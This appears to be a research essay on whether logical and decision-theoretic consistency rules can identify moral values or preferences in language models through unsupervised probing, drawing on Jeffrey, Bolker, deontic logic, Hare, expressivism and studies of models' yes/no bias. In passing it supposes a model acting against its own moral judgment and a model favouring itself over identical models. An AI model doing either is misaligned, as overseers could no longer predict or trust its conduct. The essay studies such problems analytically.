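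Even with known probabilities, the correct rule excludes little when the model is sure of the answers. Suppose a truth direction gives 1 to true statements and −1 to false ones. If the model is certain about each pair, the true statement has a weight of 1 and the false one a weight of 0, so the weighted total is always 1. The truth direction therefore passes this test for value, with 1 as the desirability of the tautology. It would fail on uncertain pairs if it gave 0 to both statements when each has a probability of 0.5, because the total would then be 0 instead of 1. Contrast pairs for value should therefore be about things the model can't already know, whereas good training pairs for a truth probe are about things it does know.

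Ten logically independent statements have 1,024 possible worlds, and all of Jeffrey's rules together still allow each world to have any desirability. Given the probabilities of the worlds, these 1,024 numbers determine the desirability of every proposition. Fixing the zero and the unit leaves 1,022 of them free. Probabilities start with almost as much freedom, with 1,023 numbers that can vary within limits. But the confidence loss for truth pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, which leaves only a choice among 1,024 worlds. Desirabilities can't be narrowed down this way because they have no endpoints to be pushed towards.

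The theory also assumes that the desirabilities of worlds stay fixed while beliefs change. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend it to people who also refine their values. A test that compares one text with another relies on desirabilities staying fixed, which could fail for a model if the wording of a text affects whose values the model represents.

### The same preferences with different beliefs

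In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete list of someone's preferences doesn't determine her probabilities and desirabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved this in 1966. In the version that Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, gives, we pick a number *c* and replace both functions:

$$P_c(X) = P(X)\,\big[1 + c\,V(X)\big], \qquad V_c(X) = V(X)\,\frac{1+c}{1 + c\,V(X)}$$

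The new pair represents the same preferences as long as 1 + *cV*(X) stays above some fixed positive number for every proposition X. The new probabilities still add up to 1 when the tautology's desirability is 0. To illustrate, we divide "not A" from the example above into partial recovery and no recovery, and set *c* to 0.25.

| News | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.25 | 6 | 0.625 | 3 |
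| Full or partial recovery | 0.5 | 3 | 0.875 | 2.14 |
| Partial recovery | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partial or no recovery | 0.75 | −2 | 0.375 | −5 |
| No recovery | 0.5 | −3 | 0.125 | −15 |

For a full recovery, the factor 1 + *cV* is 2.5, so its probability becomes 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 and its desirability becomes 6 × 1.25 / 2.5 = 3. The order from best news to worst is the same in both pairs of columns. But the first person thinks no recovery is the most likely of the three outcomes and would mind it moderately, while the second thinks it is the least likely and would find it dreadful. We could not work out which person we are dealing with from their preferences between these propositions.

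In the table, *c* must lie between −1/6 and 1/3 for every probability to stay positive. More extreme desirabilities narrow this range. For someone whose preferences have neither an upper nor a lower bound, it shrinks to zero, which makes the probabilities unique. Joyce thinks rational people shouldn't have such preferences, so the probabilities are normally ambiguous.

Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, explains the result geometrically, using a representation he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Multiply each proposition's desirability by its probability to get *Q* = *PV*, and draw the proposition as an arrow with coordinates (*P*, *Q*). The arrow for "A or B", when the two exclude each other, is the sum of the arrows for A and B. Desirability is *Q* divided by *P*, the arrow's slope, so steeper upward arrows are better news. In these coordinates, Bolker's transformation becomes

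$$P_c = P + c\,Q, \qquad Q_c = (1+c)\,Q$$

which only slants and stretches the picture. More generally, any linear transformation that doesn't produce a mirror image preserves the order of the slopes, provided that all the arrows still point to the right.

Demski's example is a traveller who can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. All four combinations are equally likely, so going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25. Demski then rotates the arrows by 30 degrees. Going left is still better, now by 0.97 to 0.29, but the beliefs have become strange. The probability of being in Left World is about 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if he goes right, as though his choice were evidence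 about the geography. (Demski reports that the paths in Right World now differ by 0.9, but his numbers imply about 1.45.)

Some readers of the post doubted that this was more than a mathematical trick, and one preferred to derive probabilities from rules about belief alone. Demski later said that a large part of his point was that an agent's expected values for events need not be expectations of any utility function. That makes the picture more relevant to a probe. Suppose a model represents *P* and *Q* along two directions. The slanted quantity *P* + *cQ* would also lie along a direction, and would add up over incompatible propositions just as *P* does. A search based on such rules might find the plane that contains both quantities, but the rules wouldn't determine which direction in the plane is belief.

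### Outcomes worth more in some states than in others

Savage's theorem assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. With that assumption, it yields a single probability function, which seems to avoid the problem. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane objected that preferences can't confirm the assumption.

Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 in the first case and a bet that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the two equally likely. But the bets can also be described as paying 100 yen and 200 yen. If instead a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the first case twice as likely to accept half the prize, so her probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

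Both accounts predict every bet she makes. Savage requires her to rank outcomes the same way in each state, but both accounts meet this requirement, because she prefers more money to less in each state, whichever currency we count in. In general, a bet reveals only the product of a state's probability and the worth of the prize in that state, so we can double the probability and halve the worth without changing any choice.

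The same doubt arises with a language model that keeps steering a conversation away from some topic. The model may assign a high probability to harm, or it may assign a low probability but give the harm a lot of weight. The two cases need different corrections, but the model's choices may be the same in both.

### What known probabilities would settle

Joyce replies that we shouldn't expect to infer beliefs from preferences. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events are unlikely. Joyce therefore adds separate rules for how confident a person is in one proposition compared with another. If those comparisons are rich enough, a 1964 theorem by Villegas shows that only one probability function fits them. With that function fixed, desirability is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

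Little information about belief is needed. In the hospital table, one probability is enough to determine *c*, because a person who gives no recovery a probability of 0.5 must have *c* = 0, and one who gives it 0.125 must have *c* = 0.25. Comparisons of likelihood without numbers can also be enough. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that two different probability functions on the infinite set of propositions in Bolker's theorem must rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood. In the table, they rank full recovery and no recovery differently. Knowing that the trader thinks both exchange rates equally likely would likewise show that she values dollars steadily, not yen.

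This reply is stronger for a language model than for a person whose choices are all we can observe. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two accounts can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and with a model we can look for the difference in its activations. A truth probe might supply the probabilities, but they would have to be accurate, and Fry and colleagues found a probe that was very confident while being right about half the time. Errors in the probabilities directly affect the desirabilities we infer. If the tautology has desirability 0, a probability of 0.25 for recovery makes the good news three times as strong as the bad. If the probe wrongly gives 0.625, the bad news comes out stronger, by 5 to 3.

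Even perfect probabilities would remove only the freedom that Bolker described, and his theorem assumes a known preference ordering, which a search for a value direction doesn't have. If the probability of recovery is 0.25, desirabilities of 6 for recovery and −2 for no recovery satisfy the negation rule, but so do −6 and 2. The expected changes in the hospital's income, its paperclip use and the patient's pain also satisfy it, because learning whether he recovers changes what we expect of all of them.

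## Negation and universalizability in moral judgments

Anyone who accepts a moral sentence such as "stealing is wrong" has to reject its negation. Moral sentences therefore suit contrast-consistent search better than desirabilities, whose negation rule involved an unknown probability. But "wrong" has several everyday opposites, most of which aren't its negation.

### Three opposites of "wrong"

Suppose Maria is deciding whether to donate a kidney to a stranger. Many people think this is optional, so that she does nothing wrong whether she donates or not. On that view, the sentences have these truth values:

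| Sentence | True? |
|---|---|
| Donating is wrong. | no |
| Donating is not wrong. | yes |
| Donating is right. | depends on the meaning of "right" |
| Not donating is wrong. | no |

Only the first two sentences must have opposite truth values. "Right" can mean "not wrong", which makes the third sentence true, or "what one ought to do", which makes it false, like the first and the last.

A contrast pair made of "Donating is wrong" and "Not donating is wrong" therefore leads the search toward wrong probabilities. The correct probabilities are 0 and 0, which have a loss of 1. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 has no loss, although its output implies that it is wrong for Maria to donate. An output of 0 and 1 also has no loss, although it implies that everyone who keeps both kidneys is doing wrong. If both options were wrong, the correct probabilities would be 1 and 1, with a loss of 2, or 1 with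 Farquhar and colleagues' correction.

The probe's answer depends only on which of the two texts scores higher. For an optional act, neither text should score higher, so any other difference between them can decide the answer. For example, a direction that tracks admiration would give the text in favour of donating a higher score, and we might wrongly conclude that the model represents donating as a duty.

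Clear-cut examples won't reveal the mistake. The loss requires one statement in each pair to be true and the other false, and "Stealing is wrong" and "Not stealing is wrong" meet that requirement. A probe can therefore do well on theft, murder and rescue and still be unable to represent an optional act. It is safer to pair "Donating is wrong" with "Donating is not wrong", or to ask whether donating is wrong and pair the answers "Yes" and "No".

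### What attitude "not wrong" expresses

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval instead of describing facts. In the simplest version, to think that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of stealing. This makes negation hard to explain, because "Jane thinks that stealing is wrong" has three places for "not" and "Jane disapproves of stealing" has only two.

| What Jane thinks | As disapproval | As "being for" |
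|---|---|---|
| She thinks stealing is wrong. | She disapproves of stealing. | She is for blaming people for stealing. |
| She doesn't think stealing is wrong. | She doesn't disapprove of stealing. | She isn't for blaming people for stealing. |
| She thinks stealing is not wrong. | ? | She is for not blaming people for stealing. |
| She thinks not stealing is wrong. | She disapproves of not stealing. | She is for blaming people for not stealing. |

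We can't fill the gap with "She doesn't disapprove of stealing", because that is also true of someone who has never thought about it. Nicholas Unwin raised this problem in 1999, and Mark Schroeder built on his work in *Being For*, which was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

A popular reply is that "stealing is not wrong" expresses toleration of stealing, a different attitude from disapproval. The expressivist has to explain why disapproving of stealing and tolerating it are inconsistent. Believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't are inconsistent because they are the same attitude towards contradictory claims. That explanation doesn't cover disapproval and toleration, which are different attitudes towards the same act, and declaring that they conflict assumes what the expressivist has to explain. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their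 Problem with Negation*, argues that the best attempts at an explanation by Gibbard, Dreier, and Horgan and Timmons all fail.

Schroeder's own solution is in the last column of the table. It splits disapproval into a general attitude, being for, and the object of that attitude, such as blaming people for stealing. That creates a third place for "not". Being for blaming and being for not blaming are now the same attitude towards contradictory things, just as believing that it is raining and believing that it is not raining are. John Skorupski objected that the account still doesn't distinguish "stealing is not wrong" from "not stealing is wrong", and Schroeder takes up this objection in *Skorupski on Being For* (2012). The objection looks mistaken, because the last two rows of the table differ in whether "not" applies to the blaming or to the stealing.

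Schroeder claims that this is the only solution, but others disagree. *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* defends two alternatives, one based on what a speaker commits herself to and the other on what it is for a sentence to express a state of mind. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* finds the same puzzle in nonmoral sentences. Its solution is that "forbidden" and "permissible" contain hidden quantifiers, words like "all" and "some". If "forbidden" means that all acceptable options exclude an act, "not" can go before or after "all". Schroeder told 3:AM Magazine that negation is only the simplest case of a more general problem about structure.

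A probe that scores acts has a similar problem. If a direction measures how strongly a model disapproves of whatever the text describes, a low score for "stealing" could mean that the model represents stealing as not wrong, or that it represents no view at all. Negating the description gives "not stealing", but the negation needed is "stealing is not wrong". A search based on negation consistency therefore has to score whole moral sentences by whether the model accepts them.

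### How many moral codes are consistent

Deontic logic studies the rules that govern obligations. *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* describes the common treatment, in which an act is obligatory if it happens in all ideal worlds, the possible worlds where everything goes as it should. It is forbidden if it happens in none of them, and optional if it happens in some but not all. Standard deontic logic assumes that at least one world is ideal. An act and its opposite therefore can't both be obligatory, because both would have to happen in the same ideal world.

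Moral dilemmas are an objection to this rule. Suppose a surgeon promises two patients that she will be at their operations, and the hospital then schedules both for the same hour. She seems obliged to keep each promise, but there is no possible world in which she keeps both, so on this theory no world is ideal. A defender of the rule can reply that the weaker promise stops being an obligation. But the surgeon still owes that patient an apology, which is hard to explain if she didn't break an obligation. A model trained on human writing may well represent both obligations, and a loss that enforced the rule would penalise a probe for finding them.

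The theory also gives odd results when there is no dilemma. If you ought to post a letter, you post it in every ideal world. You therefore post it or burn it in every ideal world, so the theory implies that you ought to post it or burn it. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* argues that avoiding such paradoxes requires giving up ideal worlds. It proposes starting from a preference relation instead, with the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. This replaces a free choice of ideal worlds with a free choice of ranking.

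The standard theory has an advantage over the rules for preference and desirability because it treats "obligatory" and "forbidden" differently. "A and B" is obligatory exactly when A is obligatory and B is obligatory, since both happen in every ideal world. "Forbidden" does not follow this rule. Drinking and driving is forbidden, but drinking alone may be fine, and so may driving. A probe that had swapped the two words would violate the rule by labeling drinking and driving obligatory but neither part obligatory.

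The rule for "and" identifies which end of a direction means "obligatory", but it doesn't limit what can be obligatory. Any non-empty set of ideal worlds gives a consistent code. Take two independent statements, that a doctor tells the patient the truth and that she tells the family. They allow four possible worlds, and these are some of the codes:

| Ideal worlds | Telling the patient | Telling the family |
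|---|---|---|
| Both know | obligatory | obligatory |
| Both know, or only the patient | obligatory | optional |
| Only the family knows | forbidden | obligatory |
| Neither knows | forbidden | forbidden |
| Both know, or neither | optional, but must match | optional, but must match |
| All four | optional | optional |

Each of the four worlds can be ideal or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of ideal worlds. Excluding the empty set leaves 15 codes, whereas there are only 4 possible truth assignments, one for each world. Ten independent statements give 1,024 worlds and 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 codes, a number with 309 digits.

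The code in the fourth row reverses the one in the first by putting the opposite of every act in its ideal world. Both codes satisfy the rule for "and", so we can't use logic to tell whether the code a probe found is decent or cruel, although we can find out whether the probe has confused "must" with "must not".

The bad contrast pair from Maria's case requires exactly one of "doing X is wrong" and "not doing X is wrong" to be true for every X. No act would then be optional, so only one world could be ideal. That would leave 4 of the 15 codes or, for ten statements, 1,024 of the 309-digit number of codes. The search would narrow down the codes about as much as it does for truth, but only if we assume that morality settles every choice a person makes.

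### Judging like cases alike

Moral judgments are also subject to universalizability, a rule with no obvious counterpart in the logic of "not" and "and". R. M. Hare held that we contradict ourselves if we judge two situations differently while admitting that they share all their universal properties, meaning those we can describe without naming any particular person, place or time. Supervenience is the related claim that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It is about the moral facts themselves, whereas universalizability constrains the person judging, but both require the same score for cases that are alike.

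The rule can exclude most ways of judging a set of cases. Suppose four stories each appear three times with different names, making twelve cases. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to mark the cases right or wrong. If the names make no moral difference, the rule leaves only 2⁴ = 16.

Universalizability can also exclude directions, which transitivity couldn't do. We could give a model "Anna lied to Ben about the price" and "Ben lied to Anna about the price", and reject any direction that scores them differently. This would exclude a direction that tracks whether Anna benefits, but not one that tracks the number of words or how much money changed hands.

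Harder cases require moral judgment before we can apply the rule. No two real situations are exactly alike, so someone has to decide which differences are relevant. A racist can claim to treat like cases alike because he counts skin colour as a relevant difference, and skin colour is a universal property.

Universalizability doesn't fix the sign either. If like cases have equal scores, they still have equal scores after we swap "right" and "wrong" throughout the code. The 16 remaining codes form 8 pairs of opposites, and supervenience also doesn't determine which code in each pair is correct.

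Moral beliefs should satisfy the rule, at least on Hare's view, but the values that drive a model's behaviour needn't. If a model acts in ways that favour itself over otherwise identical models, a search that requires universalizability will reject the direction responsible, which is one of the directions we'd most like to find.

Harry Gensler combines several such rules in *Formal Ethics*, a book about logical consistency, conscientiousness, impartiality and the golden rule. His golden rule, as jorndoe (2022) quotes it in the forum post *Gensler's Golden Rule*, forbids only the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling that someone do it to me in the same situation. A car dealer who hides faulty brakes but wouldn't accept such treatment is inconsistent. He could become consistent by telling his customers about the brakes, or by becoming willing to buy cars with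 hidden faults. If we take his unwillingness as fixed, however, the rule excludes the deception.

### Hare's argument and the fanatic

Hare tried to derive substantive moral conclusions from universalizability in the same way. He thought moral judgments are also prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do this" thereby prescribes doing it. *Freedom and Reason* (1963) applies these two rules to a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison.

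1. B considers the judgment "I ought to send A to prison because he won't pay."
2. By universalizability, he must then accept that any creditor in the same position ought to do the same, so C ought to send B to prison.
3. By prescriptivity, accepting this means prescribing his own imprisonment.
4. He doesn't want to go to prison, so he can't sincerely prescribe it, and he must give up the judgment he started with.

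C doesn't have to exist, because B only has to consider a hypothetical case in which he is the debtor, with the debtor's wants. The argument lets us reject a moral judgment, but it doesn't prove that any particular judgment is right.

In his later *Moral Thinking*, Hare has the judge imagine occupying every position in turn and give each person's preferences their full strength. Suppose B's preference for sending A to prison has a strength of 2, and A's preference against it has a strength of 9. Someone who must occupy both positions would reject imprisonment, by 9 to 2. If A and B had the opposite preferences, the same procedure would recommend prison. The procedure gives a definite answer, which is much more than universalizability alone provides, but it needs everyone's preferences as inputs, measured on a common scale. Choices between lotteries don't provide such a scale.

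Hare himself raises the problem of the fanatic, a Nazi who believes that Jews ought to be killed and sincerely accepts that he ought to be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. The fanatic passes the test that B failed because he cares more about his ideal than about his own life. In his chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), Hare presents a liberal's case against the fanatic and uses it to show the limits of moral reasoning. He thought true fanatics were rare, since most people who hold such views haven't fully imagined the victim's position. In *Moral Thinking*, he treats the fanatic's ideal as one more preference, which would have to outweigh all the victims' preferences.

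This later answer depends on a doubtful step. The fanatic can know that he would desperately want to live if he were the victim, without now wanting to be spared in that situation. Hare recognised the difference but thought that anyone who fully appreciated what the victim wants would come to have the same want. We can easily imagine someone who understands suffering very well and is not moved by it, and some torturers may be like this. A language model would fail in a corresponding way if it represented values accurately but those representations had no influence on what it did.

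### Accepting a moral sentence and acting on it

Researchers can use negation consistency to look for what a model accepts as morally true, just as they use it to look for what the model accepts about Paris or cats. At best, they would find the model's moral beliefs. As before, they could instead find the views of an average author or of a character in the prompt.

Whether moral beliefs guide action is a separate question. If Hare or the expressivists are right about people, someone who sincerely accepts that an act is wrong already has some motive to avoid it. A probe for accepted moral sentences would then give us some evidence about the values that drive behaviour. But in the hospital story, OLMo-3 usually acted against its own judgment. An expressivist could reply that the model didn't sincerely accept that judgment, but this defines sincerity by behaviour. We would then have to observe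 the model's behaviour before we could interpret the probe, which was supposed to help us predict that behaviour.

### Whether models respect moral negation

If a model contradicts itself when someone negates a moral question, a search based on negation may have nothing coherent to find. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people in four studies. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and that 13 of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

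A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas. Unlike the participants, most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. A third study, with 491 people, found the same with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on these dilemmas the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

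Some of the paired "no" answers could be consistent. 404 Media describes the paired questions as asking whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something, and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. If the act is optional, "no" is the right answer to both. But people showed much less bias, so this explains the result only if the models consider many more acts optional than people do. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" is still inconsistent, because the person has to do one or the other.

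The bias may come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. Dolan reports that in the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had a strong bias, while the original model and a version fine-tuned on psychology experiments didn't. This is mildly encouraging for an unsupervised search, because the bias may be a way of answering that the models learned on top of more consistent judgments.

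Later work supports that reading more clearly for larger models than for small ones. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a proposal that someone should or should not do something. The models had to agree or disagree with the proposal. If no act is optional, a model should agree with exactly one of the two proposals, so the two rates of agreement should add up to 100%.

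| Models | Agree with "should" (%) | Agree with "should not" (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24 | 23 | 47 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 66 | 91 |
| Four Chinese models | 37 | 79 | 116 |

Elkins and Chun point out that "should" and "should not" can both be false, so a low total isn't necessarily a contradiction. They doubt that this explains their results, because only 1 of 198 hand-coded responses called the act permissible but not required. The models had to choose before giving reasons, though, and in 13% of those responses the reasons contradicted the choice. The rate was 32% for the small open models, which makes their choices poor evidence of any judgment.

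Averages can also hide large inconsistencies. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The US models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it, but only 2% of the time that he should not.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined the bias that Cheung and colleagues had found. He ran 1.35 million trials with ten models on 20 moral dilemmas. In some trials he asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and in others whether it opposed the action. His scale runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to 1 for one that always answers "yes".

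Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed before "no". Huang reversed the printed order, which let him split the score into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for its position. This implies a score of about −0.49 when "no" was printed first. Someone who neither approves nor opposes could consistently answer "no" to both questions, but that wouldn't explain why the printed order matters. Letting the model reason moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

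A score near zero doesn't guarantee consistency either. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, scored −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, he found a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question asked, whether it asked about approval or opposition. With ordinary wording, a bias towards the word "no" could cancel this out. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' answers are highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

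The judgments behind these answers look much steadier. Huang asked the models to state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses, and the two classifiers never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with numerical ratings that Huang collected separately.

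Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found a similar pattern in eight models and six languages, using up to 105 short stories. On average, the models were 22 percentage points less likely to call an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?". Negative questions more often led to replies in which the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence. This happened in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and 31.3% of replies to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". The models had mostly kept the same judgment and changed what "yes" meant, since their full sentences still closely matched what they wrote when they could answer freely, with a correlation of 0.94 across stories.

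These are all tests of what models write, not of their activations. Huang's account of the bias gives some reason to think that a probe could avoid it. He treats a model's support for a course of action as a number θ, adds a fixed pull *m* when "yes" expresses support, and subtracts it when "no" does. The probability of supporting the course is then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

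where *s* controls how sharply the answer changes with θ. Suppose *m* is −0.4 and *s* is 0.2. If the model is nearly undecided, with θ = 0.1, it supports the course 18% of the time when that requires "yes" and 92% of the time when it requires "no". If it is strongly in favour, with θ = 0.9, the figures are 92% and almost 100%. The same pull therefore has a large effect on hard questions and hardly any on easy ones.

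If the activations contain the same fixed pull, contrast-consistent search should remove it by subtracting the averages of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. The subtraction wouldn't help with negative questions. If "Yes" consistently has the opposite meaning after "Wasn't", the judgment stays intact and we only have another sign ambiguity. But if the meaning of "Yes" varies from one question to the next, the pairs can't isolate the model's judgment.

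## Whether full coherence would settle what is valuable

Each rule so far allows many sets of values, but all the rules together might allow only one. Imagine people who know all the nonmoral facts, whose preferences fit expected utility theory, who judge like cases alike, and who never contradict themselves about what is wrong. Many philosophers think such people could still want opposite things. Others, mostly in the tradition of Kant, argue they would all have to accept the same basic morality.

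### The coherent Caligula

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that preferences can't be true or false because they don't describe anything. He thought a preference conflicts with reason only indirectly, when it depends on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't achieve her end. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

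Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Christine Korsgaard's lectures on Kantian ethics, gave the problem a face. His ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Compare him with a saint who wants only to make them suffer as little as possible. Both rank prospects by the expected amount of suffering, in opposite orders, so both satisfy expected utility theory. Caligula can also judge like cases alike if, like Hare's fanatic, he accepts that anyone in his position ought to torture him. The argument against coherence then needs only three premises:

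1. The rules of coherence restrict how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever those attitudes are about.
2. Caligula and the saint can each satisfy every rule while agreeing on all the nonmoral facts.
3. Their values conflict.

So coherence and nonmoral knowledge don't single out one set of values. The argument doesn't assume Hume's claim that preferences can't be false. That claim supports the further conclusion that neither man is mistaken, but someone who thinks Caligula is badly mistaken can accept the argument and say that his mistake isn't incoherence.

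Derek Parfit thought that rationality requires more than coherence and true beliefs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or Tuesdays, but Parfit thought his preference was still irrational.

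Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. According to Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways to imagine him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes on Tuesday horrified at the operation he has scheduled. His earlier and later selves then conflict, which could explain why he seems irrational. In the second, he stays indifferent even while the surgeon is cutting. Street thinks this second man is very strange but makes no mistake. She says much the same of Caligula, who on her view has reason to torture people, although the rest of us have every reason to stop him.

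One can object that a man who doesn't mind the operation isn't in agony, so Street has removed the feature that made Parfit's case troubling. That dispute is about whether the man is mistaken. The argument requires only that he could be coherent, and Parfit and Street agree that he could.

Coherent views about what to pursue can conflict even when none of them is monstrous. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, compared the view that each person should pursue her own good with the view that she should pursue everyone's. As *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) recounts, he found each view coherent but could not identify a principle to decide between them, and he concluded that practical reason as a whole was not coherent.

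### Deriving morality from agency

Alan Gewirth and Korsgaard deny that Caligula is fully coherent. They argue that acting at all commits a person to respecting other people. If they are right, premise 2 is false.

Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) runs roughly as follows, from the point of view of someone who is acting:

1. I am acting for some purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must have them.
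3. I therefore have a right to them, and other people ought not to take them away.
4. What gives me this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. By universalizability, every other agent has the same right.

Most critics, including Bernard Williams, attack the third step. A chess player needs to defend her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to stop attacking it. Similarly, Caligula can regard his freedom as essential and fight for it without claiming that anyone has a duty to respect it. Universalizing his attitude shows only that everyone has reason to fight for their own freedom.

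Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's main defender, replies that someone who doesn't claim the right must accept that others may interfere with her freedom, and that she can't accept this while insisting that she must have that freedom. But "may" is ambiguous. The chess player accepts that her opponent may attack, in the sense that the rules allow it, but she is still determined to prevent the attack. Gewirth needs the extra premise that an agent's necessary needs are claims on other people, and consistency doesn't provide it.

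In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that people can step back from their desires and therefore need reasons to act on them. Those reasons come from roles in which they value themselves, such as parent or doctor. Someone can give up any one of these roles, but because she is a reflective creature, she needs some such role to have reasons at all. Korsgaard calls this reflective nature humanity, and infers that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity.

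To get from there to other people's humanity, Korsgaard adds that reasons are public. She compares them with the meanings of words, which Wittgenstein argued could not be private to one person. She argues that if someone you are tormenting shouts at you to stop, you can't hear the shout as mere noise, and in understanding it you have already recognised a reason. The usual objection is that understanding a reason is different from sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help. Caligula may need to understand his victims' reasons to torment them effectively.

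David Enoch raises another objection, this time to the whole strategy. Even if agency involves a commitment to morality, Caligula could say that he is content to be a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except take on that commitment. Defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because even asking for a reason to be an agent is something an agent does. This is a good reply to someone who wonders whether to be an agent, but it helps less with Caligula, who makes plans, weighs evidence and carries out his decisions. If that is enough for agency, then agency doesn't require morality. Korsgaard answers in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that bad action is defective action, because only moral principles fully unify a person, but Caligula has a single aim and seems more unified than most of us.

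Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it may not determine a complete morality, because people who value the humanity of others can still disagree about what that requires. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, examines her reasons for rejecting consequentialism, the view that we should bring about the best results. He had earlier argued that someone who values humanity should promote it as much as possible, even at some people's expense, whereas Korsgaard thinks that valuing humanity forbids using people in this way.

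### Whether rational people would converge

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Full rationality includes knowing the relevant facts, having no false beliefs and making her desires as coherent and unified as possible. For example, someone who wants to help her neighbour, her colleague and a stranger on the train can make better sense of these desires by acquiring a general desire to help people. Smith expects that if everybody became fully rational, they would converge on the same desires about what to do in each situation. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind that morality claims to provide.

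Smith's extra premise is that people who start with different desires would end up with the same ones. But making desires more unified extends whatever pattern they already have, so a person who enjoys hurting her neighbour, her colleague and a stranger can unify her desires just as well by acquiring a general desire to hurt people.

Smith replies that moral argument has produced agreement, as it did about slavery, and that remaining disagreements often come from ignorance, self-interest or religious authority. This is evidence about human beings, who share many desires to begin with, but it is weak evidence about Caligula, who doesn't share them. Smith has since argued that any ideal agent must want to help other agents and not interfere with them, because she needs the same from her own future self. This moves him closer to Gewirth and Korsgaard, and the difficult step is again from the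 agent's own agency to everyone else's.

### Reflective equilibrium and its starting judgments

Moral philosophers seldom try to refute Caligula before starting their own work. Most use some version of reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she makes confidently, in calm conditions and without a personal stake in the answer. She looks for principles that fit them, then revises the judgments, the principles or both until they all agree. In the wide version, she must also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

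Suppose she believes that people should do whatever saves the most lives. She also believes that a surgeon mustn't kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. These conflict, and she can restore coherence by changing either one:

| Change | Resulting view |
|---|---|
| Give up the judgment about the surgeon | Saving the most lives always comes first. |
| Restrict the principle | People should save the most lives, but not by killing. |

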